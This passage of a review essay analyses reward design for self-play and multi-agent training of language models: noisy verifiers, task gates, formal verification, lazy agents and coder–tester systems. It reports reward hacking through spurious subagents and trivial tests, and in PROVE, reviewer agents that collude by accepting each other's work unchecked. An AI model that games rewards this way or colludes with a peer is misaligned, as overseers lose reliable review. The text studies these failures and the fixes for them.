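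This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier one, in which 5% leakage from the start left accuracy at 0.668. There is no obvious reason for a late leak to do more damage than an early one. The paper reports no repeated runs, so chance may account for some of the difference.

### Comparison with noisy checkers

Training on a fixed set of tasks can tolerate a surprising amount of error in the reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. They summarize its quality with Youden's index:

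J = chance of accepting a right answer − chance of accepting a wrong answer

If a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.6. Right answers then earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.3, so GRPO still favours the right ones. In a simplified model of GRPO, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at this rate:

rate of change of p = −η × J × p²(1 − p)² ÷ σ

Here η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear and noise only slows the process. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues saw the same change of direction at J = 0 when they added artificial noise to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python.

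In practice, training can suffer well before J reaches zero. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 Python problems and randomly inverted the test results for all the answers to a problem at once. Inverting them 20% of the time reduces the average advantage to 60% of its normal size, because 80% of the updates point the right way and 20% the opposite way. At noise rates up to 20%, the model's score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0% it reached with clean rewards. At 30% it was about 2 points lower, and from 40% it dropped substantially. These estimates are imprecise, and the confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

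The kind of error also matters. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that predicted their results, the trained model's score peaked at 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter verifier, compared with 90.0% with clean rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked at only 70.4% and then declined. Both verifiers recognized more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. Random errors partly cancel out because they change each time the problem comes up, but a solver can learn to exploit consistent errors. Pu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that training tolerates up to 15% noise, though Plesner and colleagues decline to set a general threshold.

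Pu and colleagues apply Youden's index (J) to their gate, which admits every valid program, so J is 1 minus the leakage rate. Training collapsed between 20% and 40% leakage, when J was still between 0.6 and 0.8. They conclude that self-play is much more sensitive to noise than training on fixed tasks.

The comparison doesn't establish this, because Rad and colleagues' index measures how well a checker grades answers, while Pu and colleagues' measures how well a gate sorts tasks. In the leakage runs, the solver's reward never depended on the true answer. On a question where the solver's most common answer is wrong, self-consistency favours wrong answers, so the grading index would be negative even with a perfect gate. A fairer test would compare two runs with the same grounded reward and leakage rate, one with a frozen proposer and one with a proposer that learns.

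### Where the claim goes too far

Without a gate, the solvers with a grounded reward in the small language finished at 0.50 and 0.58, close to their starting accuracy of 0.53. Each score comes from 150 test problems and has a standard error of about 0.04, so neither differs clearly from 0.53. The 0.58 is also hard to distinguish from the weakest gated result, 0.60.

Pu and colleagues explain that the small language serves the same purpose as the gate, because it can't produce an ambiguous output. This is reasonable, but it narrows the case for data filtering. A solver with a grounded reward needs tasks with reliable answers, and an explicit gate is only one way to get them.

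A strict gate may not be enough either. In Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote experiment, a solver collapsed on ordinary competition problems, which a validity gate would have admitted. He and colleagues' most stable label-free reward failed after about 1,000 steps. The gated runs in *Survive or Collapse* ended by step 700, which may have been too early to show the same decline. Alternatively, the solver may have been mostly reusing old tasks by then, which could also explain the lack of decline, since He and colleagues found that small, fixed sets of problems were stable.

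The experiments also cover a narrow range of rewards. Every proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed, and none shared the solver's reward or received a bonus for quality. The results therefore can't show whether either of those alternatives would have prevented collapse without a gate.

Even the difficulty reward may have lacked its usual safeguards. The description of the rewards in *Survive or Collapse* gives only the formula 1 − solve rate. It doesn't mention two rules from Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero, which gives zero reward for unsolved tasks and −1 for proposals that fail the execution check, so the code may not have applied them. If it didn't, the ungated proposers could earn the highest reward by writing programs with unpredictable outputs. Part of the collapse would then come from a known flaw in this reward, and the experiment would be weaker evidence about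 rewards in general.

### Formal verification as a stricter filter

Running a program twice is a fairly weak test. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) used a much stricter one, a tool called Verus that proves mathematically whether a program in the Rust language meets its specification. A specification defines which inputs a function accepts and what must be true of its output. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the specification requires that the list not be empty and that the result be in the list and at least as large as every number there. Ordinary tests check only a few lists, but a program that Verus accepts meets the specification for every non-empty list.

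In each round of training:

1. The solver, a 3-billion-parameter coding model, makes ten attempts at every specification. It must write the program and any extra statements that Verus needs for the proof.
2. The researchers retrain the original model on the programs that Verus accepts, using at most one per specification.
3. The proposer sees 12 earlier specifications, with labels from "easy" to "impossible" based on the solver's latest solve rates. It then writes new ones, with equal numbers aimed at each level.
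4. The system removes duplicates and malformed specifications, and adds the rest to the pool.

Verus can't prove every correct program, so the solver doesn't train with GRPO. GRPO would penalize a correct program that Verus rejected, while the solver's training method leaves it out of the training data.

The proposer never trains on a reward. Only the examples in its prompt change, so it can't learn to exploit the solver's failures. The system is therefore not fully co-evolving, but it shows how well a strict filter can work without an adversarial reward. These are the percentages of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. All the trained versions started from the 274 specifications in the Dafny2Verus collection.

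| Version | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 24.1 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Training without new specifications | 34.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Full system | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| Full system, no check on solutions | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Full system, no difficulty labels | 60.2 | 23.0 | 13.8 |
| Full system, same examples in every prompt | 55.0 | 20.3 | 14.3 |

New specifications nearly doubled the score on Dafny2Verus when Verus checked the solutions, but brought almost no benefit without that check. Fresh examples mattered less, and difficulty labels mattered even less. The proposer controlled difficulty only loosely. The solver's average solve rate was 55% on specifications meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard. Asking only for hard specifications gave slightly worse results than asking for an even mix.

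Writing the specifications over several rounds also helped. With 1,000 new specifications in total, the score on Dafny2Verus was 21.0% when the proposer wrote them all at once and 42.3% when it wrote them over five rounds.

These results support strict filtering, but they don't show that filtering matters more than the reward. Training only on accepted programs has much the same effect as giving accepted programs a reward of 1 and all others 0, so removing the check removes both the filter and the reward.

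The check on specifications is the closest equivalent to Pu and colleagues' gate, and removing it did not change performance. Only 47.7% of the unique specifications were valid, so without the check the solver needed 2.1 times as much compute for its attempts. But Verus could never accept a solution to an invalid specification, so no attempts at invalid specifications could enter the training data. As in the small language, a reliable check on answers made a separate gate on tasks unnecessary for stability.

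### Valid tasks that teach nothing

Verus guarantees that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be worthless. If a sorting specification requires only that the output be in order, a program can satisfy it by always returning an empty list. A specification can also contradict itself, for example by accepting only inputs that are both above 10 and below 5. No such input exists, so any program meets the specification.

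Wilf and colleagues say their filter tests specifications for logical consistency as well as form. However, it runs Verus on a placeholder program that Verus trusts without proof, so a contradictory specification should still pass. The solver can then train on a verified solution to a meaningless problem. Self-Guided Self-Play had a similar problem in Lean when run without its Guide, generating valid but contorted theorems.

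A gate also can't supply new tasks when the proposer runs out of useful ones. In Pu and colleagues' gated run with grounded rewards, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer contributed new problems. It then rose more slowly as the solver reused old ones, and stalled at about step 440. Late in the strictly gated run from the leakage experiment, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool, which Pu and colleagues attribute to a separate requirement that tasks match the solver's level. Loosening the gate didn't help, and they suggest periodically adding outside tasks.

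Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, treat this kind of plateau as the central problem. They argue that self-play can keep improving a model only if each round's data contains more for it to learn than the last. To define how much a data set can teach a model of limited size and computing time, they look for the predictor P that minimizes:

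length of P's description + average of log(1 ÷ P's probability for the data)

The first term measures the patterns that the model can learn, and the second measures what still looks random to it. To estimate the first term, they add up how much easier each token becomes to predict:

learnable information ≈ sum over tokens of (prediction loss at first sight − loss after training)

The model's loss on a fair coin flip is one bit both before and after training, so the flip adds nothing to the measure. A fact the model already predicts well adds almost nothing, because its loss is close to zero at both points. A token whose loss falls from four bits to one adds three bits. The measure can therefore distinguish a random test from a task with a real pattern even if the solver fails equally often at both, which a difficulty reward can't do.

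Liu, Qi and colleagues applied the measure to self-play with Absolute Zero's three types of coding task. Learnable information fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of rising. They also report that the solver got worse and the proposer's problems became repetitive. Absolute Zero admits only programs that pass its execution check, so this is further evidence that such a check doesn't guarantee stability.

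The experiments were small, and they didn't test whether choosing tasks by learnable information would have prevented the decline. Liu, Qi and colleagues also caution that the measure is new, and that a model can learn patterns that don't help it with the tasks people care about. A filter based on this measure would still need outside evidence of which tasks are useful.

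## The case for shared rewards tied to evidence

An agent that gains when its partner succeeds has no reason to write a vague question or a test that fails at random, because its partner's failure lowers its own reward. The danger of a shared reward is that a tester and a coder can both earn it from tests that any program passes.

Researchers who favour shared rewards argue that agents go easy on each other because of what the reward measures, and that sharing a reward is harmless in itself. If a coder and a tester are rewarded only for results they can't decide between themselves, such as whether a program passes tests that someone else wrote, they gain nothing by going easy on each other. But it is hard to find such a check for everything the agents do. Agents with a shared reward may accept each other's work unchecked, leave all the work to one partner, or create helpers only to collect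 a bonus.

### Lazy agents

Checking the final answer against the truth doesn't stop one agent from doing nothing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, using ReMA, a system for mathematical reasoning in which a planner breaks the problem into steps and monitors progress, and a reasoner carries out the steps. The two agents take turns and share weights. Every turn by either agent gets the same credit, based only on whether the final answer is correct.

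The researchers measure an agent's contribution by hiding one of its turns from the model and seeing how much the model's predictions for the next turn change. During ReMA's training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero. The reasoner often left its turns blank or copied what the planner had written. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on one mathematics benchmark fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it. Over a longer stretch of training, the reward dropped to zero after 150 steps.

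Zhang, Li and colleagues trace the laziness partly to the training formula, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short exchange and 1/4 in the long one, so the update favours replies that keep the exchange short, as blank and copied ones tend to do. The researchers claim that the formula also favours short exchanges when the answer is wrong, but the same weights would then penalize the short exchange more. The bias towards laziness should therefore come mainly from problems the pair already solves.

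Their own system, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and rewards turns that influence the next one. It also lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again, with a reward for restarts that make a right answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. These are the 7B model's averages on the four benchmarks that the researchers used to test each part:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent, trained with GRPO | 46.2 |
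| ReMA | 41.0 |
| Dr. MAMR | 50.0 |
| Dr. MAMR with the division restored | 45.0 |
| Dr. MAMR without the influence reward | 43.6 |
| Dr. MAMR without the restart reward | 47.2 |

Two agents did worse than one when the division was restored or the influence reward was removed. Some benchmarks are small (on AIME 2024, the full system's lead over ReMA is two problems), so the order of the middle rows is uncertain.

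Influence is also weak evidence, because a turn can shape the next one and still be wrong. The score comes from the model's own probabilities, which training changes, so two agents could raise it by echoing each other. The check on the final answer keeps them from being rewarded for this, but it can't show which agent deserves the credit.

### Subagents created for the bonus

Paying an agent to involve others creates a different exploit. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report by the Kimi Team, describes a model that learns to divide a task among subagents working at the same time. The coordinating model tends to fall back on doing everything itself, which the team calls serial collapse. A bonus for creating subagents counters this, but the model can then create large numbers of them without dividing the task in any useful way. The team calls that spurious parallelism and classes it as reward hacking.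 Its reward has three parts:

reward = task result + λ₁ × reward for creating subagents + λ₂ × share of subtasks completed

The last term is meant to stop the model from creating subagents that achieve nothing. But trivial subtasks are easy to complete, so this term can't rule out padding. The team therefore reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. Kimi explains in its announcement of the model that the reward encourages parallel work early on and gradually shifts towards success at the task.

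The team also limits the number of critical steps. The count for each stage is the coordinator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the coordinator takes one step to create four subagents that each take ten, the stage counts as 11 steps. Adding ten idle subagents leaves the count at 11, so they bring no benefit. If one subagent takes 37 steps and the other three take one each, the count rises to 38, although the subagents still take 40 steps in total.

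On broad search tasks, the trained system scored 79.0% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and worked up to 4.5 times faster. This comparison doesn't show how much each reward term contributed. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) treats the reward as company-reported because too few details are public for anyone to reproduce it. In an outside test, *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with a moderate number.

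Only the coordinator learns in Kimi K2.5. The team froze the subagents because whether the final answer is right or wrong doesn't show which of them did their part. This avoids the credit problem behind ReMA's lazy reasoner, but it also means that Kimi K2.5 offers no evidence about agents that learn together.

### Tests that separate right programs from wrong ones

A coder and a tester can be trained together without either gaining from easy tests. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CURE, which trains one model in both roles, whereas Code-A1 uses a separate model for each. For every programming problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and CURE runs each program on all of these tests and on trusted tests supplied with the problem. A program counts as correct if it passes all of the trusted tests. The coder's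 reward is the number of trusted tests its program passes, so the model's own tests can't raise it.

An obvious reward for the tester is 1 if every correct program passes its test and 0 otherwise. This discourages tests that require a wrong output, but an easy test gets the same reward as a rigorous one and is less likely to be wrong. For a sorting function, the tester could check that an empty list comes back empty, a test almost any program would pass.

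CURE instead rewards tests for telling correct and incorrect programs apart:

- If every correct program passes, the test earns one point for each incorrect program that fails.
- If any correct program fails, the test loses one point for each incorrect program that passes.

Suppose six of the 16 programs are correct and ten are not:

| Test | Correct programs passing | Incorrect programs passing | Simple reward | CURE's reward |
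|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Searching | 6 | 3 | 1 | +7 |
| Wrong expected output | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Impossible to pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule works only if the batch contains at least one correct program. Without one, every test meets the first condition by default, and a test that no program can pass would earn the highest reward.

Wang, Yang and colleagues derive the rule from a common use of generated tests, in which a model writes several programs and keeps the one that passes the most tests. Let p be the share of tests that are correct, a the chance that an incorrect program passes a correct test, and b the chance that it passes an incorrect one. A correct program passes every correct test and, in their model, no incorrect ones. Its average lead per test is therefore:

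μ = p − [pa + (1 − p)b] = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

If μ is positive, the correct program is almost certain to win given enough tests, and a larger μ means fewer tests are needed. The simple reward only encourages a higher p, while CURE's reward also encourages lower a and b.

In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model after 100 training steps, the simple reward gave a = 42.2% and b = 14.7%, while CURE's reward gave 36.5% and 9.1%. If 80% of the tests were correct under both rewards, μ would be 0.43 with the simple reward and 0.49 with CURE's. The simple reward produced more permissive tests, but not mostly worthless ones. Even an easy test has to state the right output, which may have limited the damage, and 100 steps is a short time for an exploit to develop.

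After 350 training steps on 4,500 problems, the accuracy of the 7B and 14B models' tests rose by an average of 37.8 points, and the accuracy of their single programs rose by an average of 5.3 points. When the models chose among 16 programs using 16 of their own tests, accuracy rose by 9.0 points. Training only the coder didn't make the tests more accurate.

The tester in CURE gets more reward when the coder makes mistakes, so the two roles' incentives aren't identical. But the tester can't cause those mistakes or gain reward by inventing them, because the trusted tests decide which programs are wrong. CURE needs these tests for every training problem, though it doesn't need reference solutions. A trained tester may reduce the need for trusted tests. When tests from CURE's trained 4B model provided the reward for training a 14B model, the gains were comparable to those from trusted tests.

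### Accepting work without checking it

A reviewer often has no test to run and must rely on a record of how the work was done. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) study two copies of a model that review each other over ten episodes, in an environment that Shi, Zhang and Yang created. In each episode, each agent solves its own task, such as analysing code or extracting records. The agents then exchange five rounds of messages and accept or reject each other's answers. The rule is to accept an answer only after receiving the complete log of the partner's work.

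In the constrained version of the game, the rule requires the agents to reject because the log is too long to send. A message can hold 200 characters, so five rounds carry about 1,000, while a log typically has between 3,000 and 17,000.

The feedback rewards the agents for breaking the rule. After each episode, both agents receive 10 points for each verdict that matched the true quality of the work. The untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, solves about 87% of its tasks, so always accepting without the log earns an average of 8.7 points per verdict, while following the rule earns 1.3. After every episode, each agent also writes a private note that it keeps for later episodes. No agent accepted without the log in the first episode. After being told that their rejections were wrong, the agents wrote notes that loosened the rule, and by the sixth episode every agent had broken it. The collusion rate,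 which is the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log, was 65.0% overall.

The model's weights don't change during these ten episodes, so this is a failure of learning from memory, not a collapse in training. But the incentive would be the same if the points were a training reward.

A penalty for accepting bad work seems like a simple fix. Suppose accepting earns +1 if the work is right and −(1 + λ) if it is wrong, while rejecting earns −1 and +1 respectively. If the partner is right with probability p, blind acceptance pays better whenever:

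λ < (4p − 2) ÷ (1 − p)

The penalty therefore has to grow with the partner's competence:

| Partner's accuracy | Penalty λ needed to make rejection pay |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 87% | about 11 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

With a penalty that large, a few rare errors would dominate the training signal. Accuracy also varies between tasks and changes during training, so no fixed λ would stay right.

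### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

PROVE removes the partner's accuracy from the calculation by rewarding verdicts according to whether the log arrived:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting earns one point more than accepting, however reliable the partner is. With the log, a correct verdict earns more than rejecting unread work, so rejecting everything isn't the best strategy when the log can be sent. The environment counts the log as received if at least 99% of the original's 50-character pieces appear word for word in the partner's messages. The agents can't change the original, so they can't agree to fake its arrival.

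Each message earns a shared reward, the average of the two agents' verdict rewards, which gives an agent a reason to send the log its partner needs. A private note earns the same reward as the agent's next verdict. An agent's steps on its own task earn +1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

Luo and colleagues trained the model on 192 interactions of six episodes each, without changing the misleading feedback that the agents saw. On ten new task sequences of ten episodes each, the collusion rate fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. Task success was 87.0% before training and 86.5% after. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 4.0, so there was no detectable change, but a modest loss is still possible.

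The trained agents also rarely accepted without the log when their partner was untrained. They did so in 8.5% of verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position. Collusion stayed at or below 1.7% in every variant that reworded the rule or changed the message limit.

Crediting the agents for their own tasks raised task success and reduced collusion. After four training updates, the full method had a task success rate of 86.7% and a collusion rate of 8.3%, compared with 80.8% and 25.0% for a version without this credit. Since one set of weights does both jobs, training only the reviewer had apparently made the worker less able.

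The agents learned to follow the rule much more than they learned to spot bad work. In the constrained game, they accepted wrong answers in 21 of 200 verdicts before training and in 1 after it, because they now rejected nearly all answers, including the many correct ones. In the version where the log could be sent, the published percentages imply that wrong acceptances fell only from 18 to 15 out of 200. Acceptances without the complete log were also still common in that version, at 33.0% of verdicts, down from 47.5% before training. Many of these followed a log that was nearly complete, or complete but in a different format.

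All of these results come from one environment, one kind of rule and pairs of agents. No one has tested whether a model trained on this rule would follow a different one, such as approving code only after its tests pass, or whether the method works in groups of hundreds. The method can't check rules that take judgement to apply, because comparing strings can't establish whether an argument supports a conclusion. The researchers also didn't report training a model on the outcome reward for comparison, so the claim that such training would reinforce collusion is supported only by arithmetic. Outside the laboratory, the log would have to be kept where agents can't alter it, for example in a record that only allows additions.

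### Learning to collaborate

PROVE trains both agents, but its reward would also work for a single reviewer. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that some kinds of collaboration only develop if the partners learn together. Their agents answer a question separately and then revise their answers over several rounds of discussion. A verifier model, trained to estimate the chance that an answer is correct, scores every answer.

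An agent's reward combines the score of its current answer with the average score of all the agents' later answers. Suppose there is one more round and both rounds count equally. An agent whose answer scores 0.4 but helps the group reach an average of 0.9 receives 0.65. An agent whose answer scores 0.6 and leaves the group at 0.6 receives 0.6. The more useful answer gets the larger reward even though it was less likely to be right. MAPoRL adds incentives for discussions in which agents correct errors and persuade one another, and penalties when collaboration fails.

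A simplified game illustrates why training one agent may not be enough. Each agent can either give its best independent answer or contribute a rough idea that is less likely to be right by itself. Enough rough ideas together unlock a higher reward. If the partner collaborates with probability π, Park and colleagues find that collaborating pays when:

(joint reward − independent reward) × π ≥ independent reward − reward for a rough idea

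With rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.3, this requires π to be at least 0.75. An agent training with a fixed partner that collaborates 70% of the time should therefore learn to work alone. If both agents learn, each can become a good enough partner to make collaboration worthwhile for the other. The reason to add incentives is that the same condition also lets both agents settle on working alone, since collaborating is never worthwhile when π is zero.

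In simulations of longer games, an agent trained with a fixed partner avoided collaboration even when the partner collaborated 50% to 70% of the time. Agents trained jointly collaborated much more. These simulations used the simplified game, but Park and colleagues report the same pattern for language models. Training one model alone didn't produce effective collaboration, while training the models together improved their results on several benchmarks, including some from subjects outside the training data. However, the reward is less closely tied to the truth than in CURE or PROVE, because agents that persuade one another of an error still earn reward if the verifier makes the same mistake.

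CORY, an earlier system described in *Coevolving with the Other You* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2024), duplicates a model and gives both copies the same query. One copy, the pioneer, answers first, and the other, the observer, sees that answer before writing its own. Each copy's reward is simply the sum of the two answers' scores. The copies swap roles periodically so that neither comes to depend on seeing another answer. On school mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, CORY achieved a better trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the original model than ordinary single-model training did.

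That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the shared reward from the effect of seeing another answer. The setup would also give an adversarial reward little chance to help. Neither copy writes the question, so competition can't lead them to harder ones, and the same scoring rule applies to both. Because the observer reads the pioneer's answer, a reward that pays the pioneer when the observer fails would also reward it for misleading the observer.

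If a proposer and a solver shared the sum of their rewards, the proposer could increase its reward by writing trivial problems, such as one plus one. Summing rewards works in CORY because the trainer wants good answers from both copies, whereas a solver's success on a proposer's problem may only mean that the problem was easy. A shared reward for a proposer would have to depend on something else, such as the solver's progress on problems that neither of them wrote.

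## Whether the opponents must be separate models

Absolute Zero, Self-RedTeam and SPIRAL each train one set of weights to play both sides, with a different prompt for each role. The argument for an adversarial reward is that each opponent corrects the other's shortcuts, but a model may not be able to correct its own. *CompassPlay* shares weights between the proposer and the solver in its coding experiments. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* uses separate weights for the two roles and does not explore sharing them.

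### How sharing could weaken or strengthen the contest

A proposer tends to write programs that the model already finds likely, so a solver with the same weights can easily predict their outputs. Similarly, a model that overlooks a certain kind of bug when it writes code will probably overlook it when it writes tests.

When the two roles share weights, their updates can also offset each other. If the attacker's update would raise a weight by 3 and the defender's would lower it by 2, the weight rises by only 1. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) compares the directions of the two roles' updates and reports that they conflict when the roles share weights.

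A further worry is collusion, and Absolute Zero's rewards show where it comes from. If the solver's answers are all well formed and its solve rate is s (above zero), the average rewards are:

- Solver: 1.5s − 0.5
- Proposer: 1 − s
- Total: 0.5 + 0.5s

The total is 1 for a task the solver always gets right and 0.56 for one it gets right once in eight attempts. A model that maximized the total would write easy tasks, even though the proposer's reward favours hard ones. But the usual training methods compare proposals only with other proposals, so they don't maximize the total, and the solver's success doesn't count in favour of an easy task. If a shared model does settle on easy tasks, a more likely cause is that updates for one role change the other's behaviour, or that valid hard tasks are difficult to write.

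Sharing one model between the opponents can also help. According to *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, practice at writing valid mathematical models helps the solver build them, and practice at reconstructing them from a description helps the proposer write well-formed problems. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) points out that a shared model faces a stronger opponent whenever it improves.

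Sharing one model between the opponents also saves memory, but adapters have made that saving less important. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrices and trains only two much thinner matrices for each one, whose product is added to the frozen weights. A 4,000 × 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, while a rank-32 adapter for it has 2 × 4,000 × 32 = 256,000, or 1.6% as many. *Agon* (2026), which trains two rival adapters on one base model, estimates that the second adapter takes about 2% as much memory as the base. But adapters on the same base start with nearly the same knowledge. The paper hypothesizes that its two rivals have different blind spots but does not measure this.

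### PopuLoRA: four proposers and four solvers

PopuLoRA starts from Absolute Zero's coding tasks and a frozen 7-billion-parameter model. Creus Castanyer and colleagues attach eight adapters, four for proposers and four for solvers, and train them for 200 steps:

1. The system pairs each proposer with a solver. Every adapter has a skill rating, as in competitive games, and the system favours pairs whose ratings predict a close contest.
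2. Each proposer writes a batch of problems, and its matched solver makes eight attempts at each valid one.
3. The proposer earns Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, calculated from the matched solver's solve rate.
4. Every ten steps, the system replaces the lowest-ranked quarter of each group, which here means one proposer and one solver. The replacement is either a slightly altered copy of a high-ranked adapter or a combination of two.

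The ranking subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each rating, so an adapter with few results can rank below one with a lower but more certain rating. Replacements recovered their parents' reward within 10 to 20 steps. They add variety, but new skills must come from ordinary training.

The single model and the population behaved very differently. The single model's solve rate rose to near-perfect while its programs became simpler on four measures, including length and depth of nesting. Its entropy fell almost to zero. In the population, solve rates oscillated as proposers found harder problems and solvers caught up, and the programs became more complex. (One example exaggerates the contrast. The paper shows the single model posing a function that multiplies its input by 3, but the researchers picked this as its most trivial valid problem at step 100.)

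The population averaged 27.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competitive-programming problems, compared with 17.3% for the single model. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 38.2%, compared with 34.1%.

The mathematics result is less secure than it looks. The paper's full breakdown gives the single model an average of 37.1%, with a wide spread. The main text gives the single model's scores on eight individual benchmarks, and each is one standard deviation from the breakdown's average for that benchmark, allowing for rounding. This would be expected if the breakdown averaged two runs and the main text reported one of them. The other run would then have averaged about 40% in mathematics, slightly above the population.

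### Splitting the roles or adding more opponents

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also trained a single proposer with a single solver, which separates the effect of splitting the roles from that of having a population. These are the averages from the full breakdown:

| Version | LiveCodeBench | Mathematics | All ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.3 | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| One model in both roles | 16.5 | 37.1 | 42.3 |
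| Solver from one pair | 17.3 | 40.4 | 45.4 |
| Solvers from the 4 + 4 population | 27.4 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| Solvers from an 8 + 8 population (100 steps) | 20.9 | 36.4 | 42.5 |

Splitting the roles between two models accounts for almost all of the overall gain. The solver from the single pair beat the average solver from the 4 + 4 population on seven of the ten benchmarks. Its solve rate during training also didn't settle near 100%. This is better evidence for splitting the roles than the benchmark scores are, because the single model's results are uncertain.

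Only the LiveCodeBench gain seems to need the population of adapters, and its cause is unclear. All eight adapters, including the proposers, scored between 26.9 and 27.5, which is surprisingly uniform if the gain came from specialization. Training against several opponents may still increase variety. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker produced more diverse attacks when trained against several defender models than when trained against one.

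The comparison gives each adapter as many training steps and sampled outputs as the single model, so one pair gets twice as much total training and the 4 + 4 population gets eight times as much. The population took only 1.31 times as long to train because its adapters share the work of running the base model. A pair also has twice as many trainable weights, and all of its solver's training can go to solving. Giving the single model a larger adapter and twice as many outputs would show how much of the gain comes from separation.

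### Code-A1: a tester that reads the code

Separate models may also make it safe to show one opponent the other's work. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a coder and a tester as separate models that start from the same weights. The tester reads each program before writing five tests for it. In one example, the coder's program for finding three numbers with a given sum returned the same triple more than once. The program passed the human-written tests, but the tester learned to write inputs with many repeated numbers, which exposed the fault.

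Wang, Yan and colleagues argue that a single model acting as both coder and tester would abuse its access to the program. It could write tests that its own program is sure to pass, and the reward it gained as coder would make up for what it lost as tester. Earlier systems avoid this by showing the tester only the problem description, so their tests can't target the faults in a particular program.

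Code-A1 checks every test against a reference solution. If the tester predicts the wrong output, the system substitutes the right one, and it discards tests that crash the reference solution or repeat another test. The tester therefore can't beat the coder with a wrong answer key. The system also stores tests that earlier programs failed and removes them as the coder learns to pass them. Let H be the share of these stored tests that a program passes and N the share of new tests it passes. The rewards are:

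- Coder: (H + N) ÷ 2
- Tester: 0.5 × share of its tests that are valid + 0.5 × (H − N + 1) ÷ 2

Suppose every test is valid and the program passes 60% of the stored tests and 40% of the new ones. The coder earns 0.5 and the tester 0.8. If the tester switches to easy tests that the program always passes, the coder earns 0.8 and the tester 0.65. The total rises from 1.3 to 1.45, which is the incentive to collude that the researchers fear. As in Absolute Zero, this incentive matters only if training credits the tester with the coder's reward.

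Three versions of each model trained on problems from the same collection. One used fixed tests, one used self-play with shared weights and a tester that couldn't see the code, and one used Code-A1. The averages on three coding benchmarks were:

| Model size | Untrained | Fixed tests | Shared self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3B | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
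| 7B | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 was best at every size, but it led shared self-play by just 0.3 to 1.5 points. The testers were also close. On a score combining test accuracy with the ability to catch planted faults, Code-A1's 7B tester reached 19.74, compared with 19.52 for shared self-play.

In the key experiment, the researchers hid the code from the separate tester, and the 1.5B model's average fell from 56.95 to 55.00, below the 55.88 of shared self-play. So separate weights brought no benefit at this size unless the tester could read the code. The researchers did not train a shared model whose tester could read the code, which is the setup they argue would fail through collusion.

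Even when the tester and coder had separate weights, a tester rewarded only for validity still converged on trivial tests, and the coder's reward became inflated. Adding the opposing part of the reward prevented this, but training with that part alone became unstable.

The contest also may not need to continue throughout training. A new 1.5B coder trained on a fixed set of tests from Code-A1's trained tester averaged 56.75, only 0.2 points below the full system. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having better tests.

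### ACE: one model, but two adapters

*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) describes a single model that alternates between writing programs and trying to make them crash. For each problem, it writes 16 programs and 16 test inputs. When writing the inputs, the model sees only the problem and doesn't predict the outputs, so it can't supply wrong answers to check the programs against.

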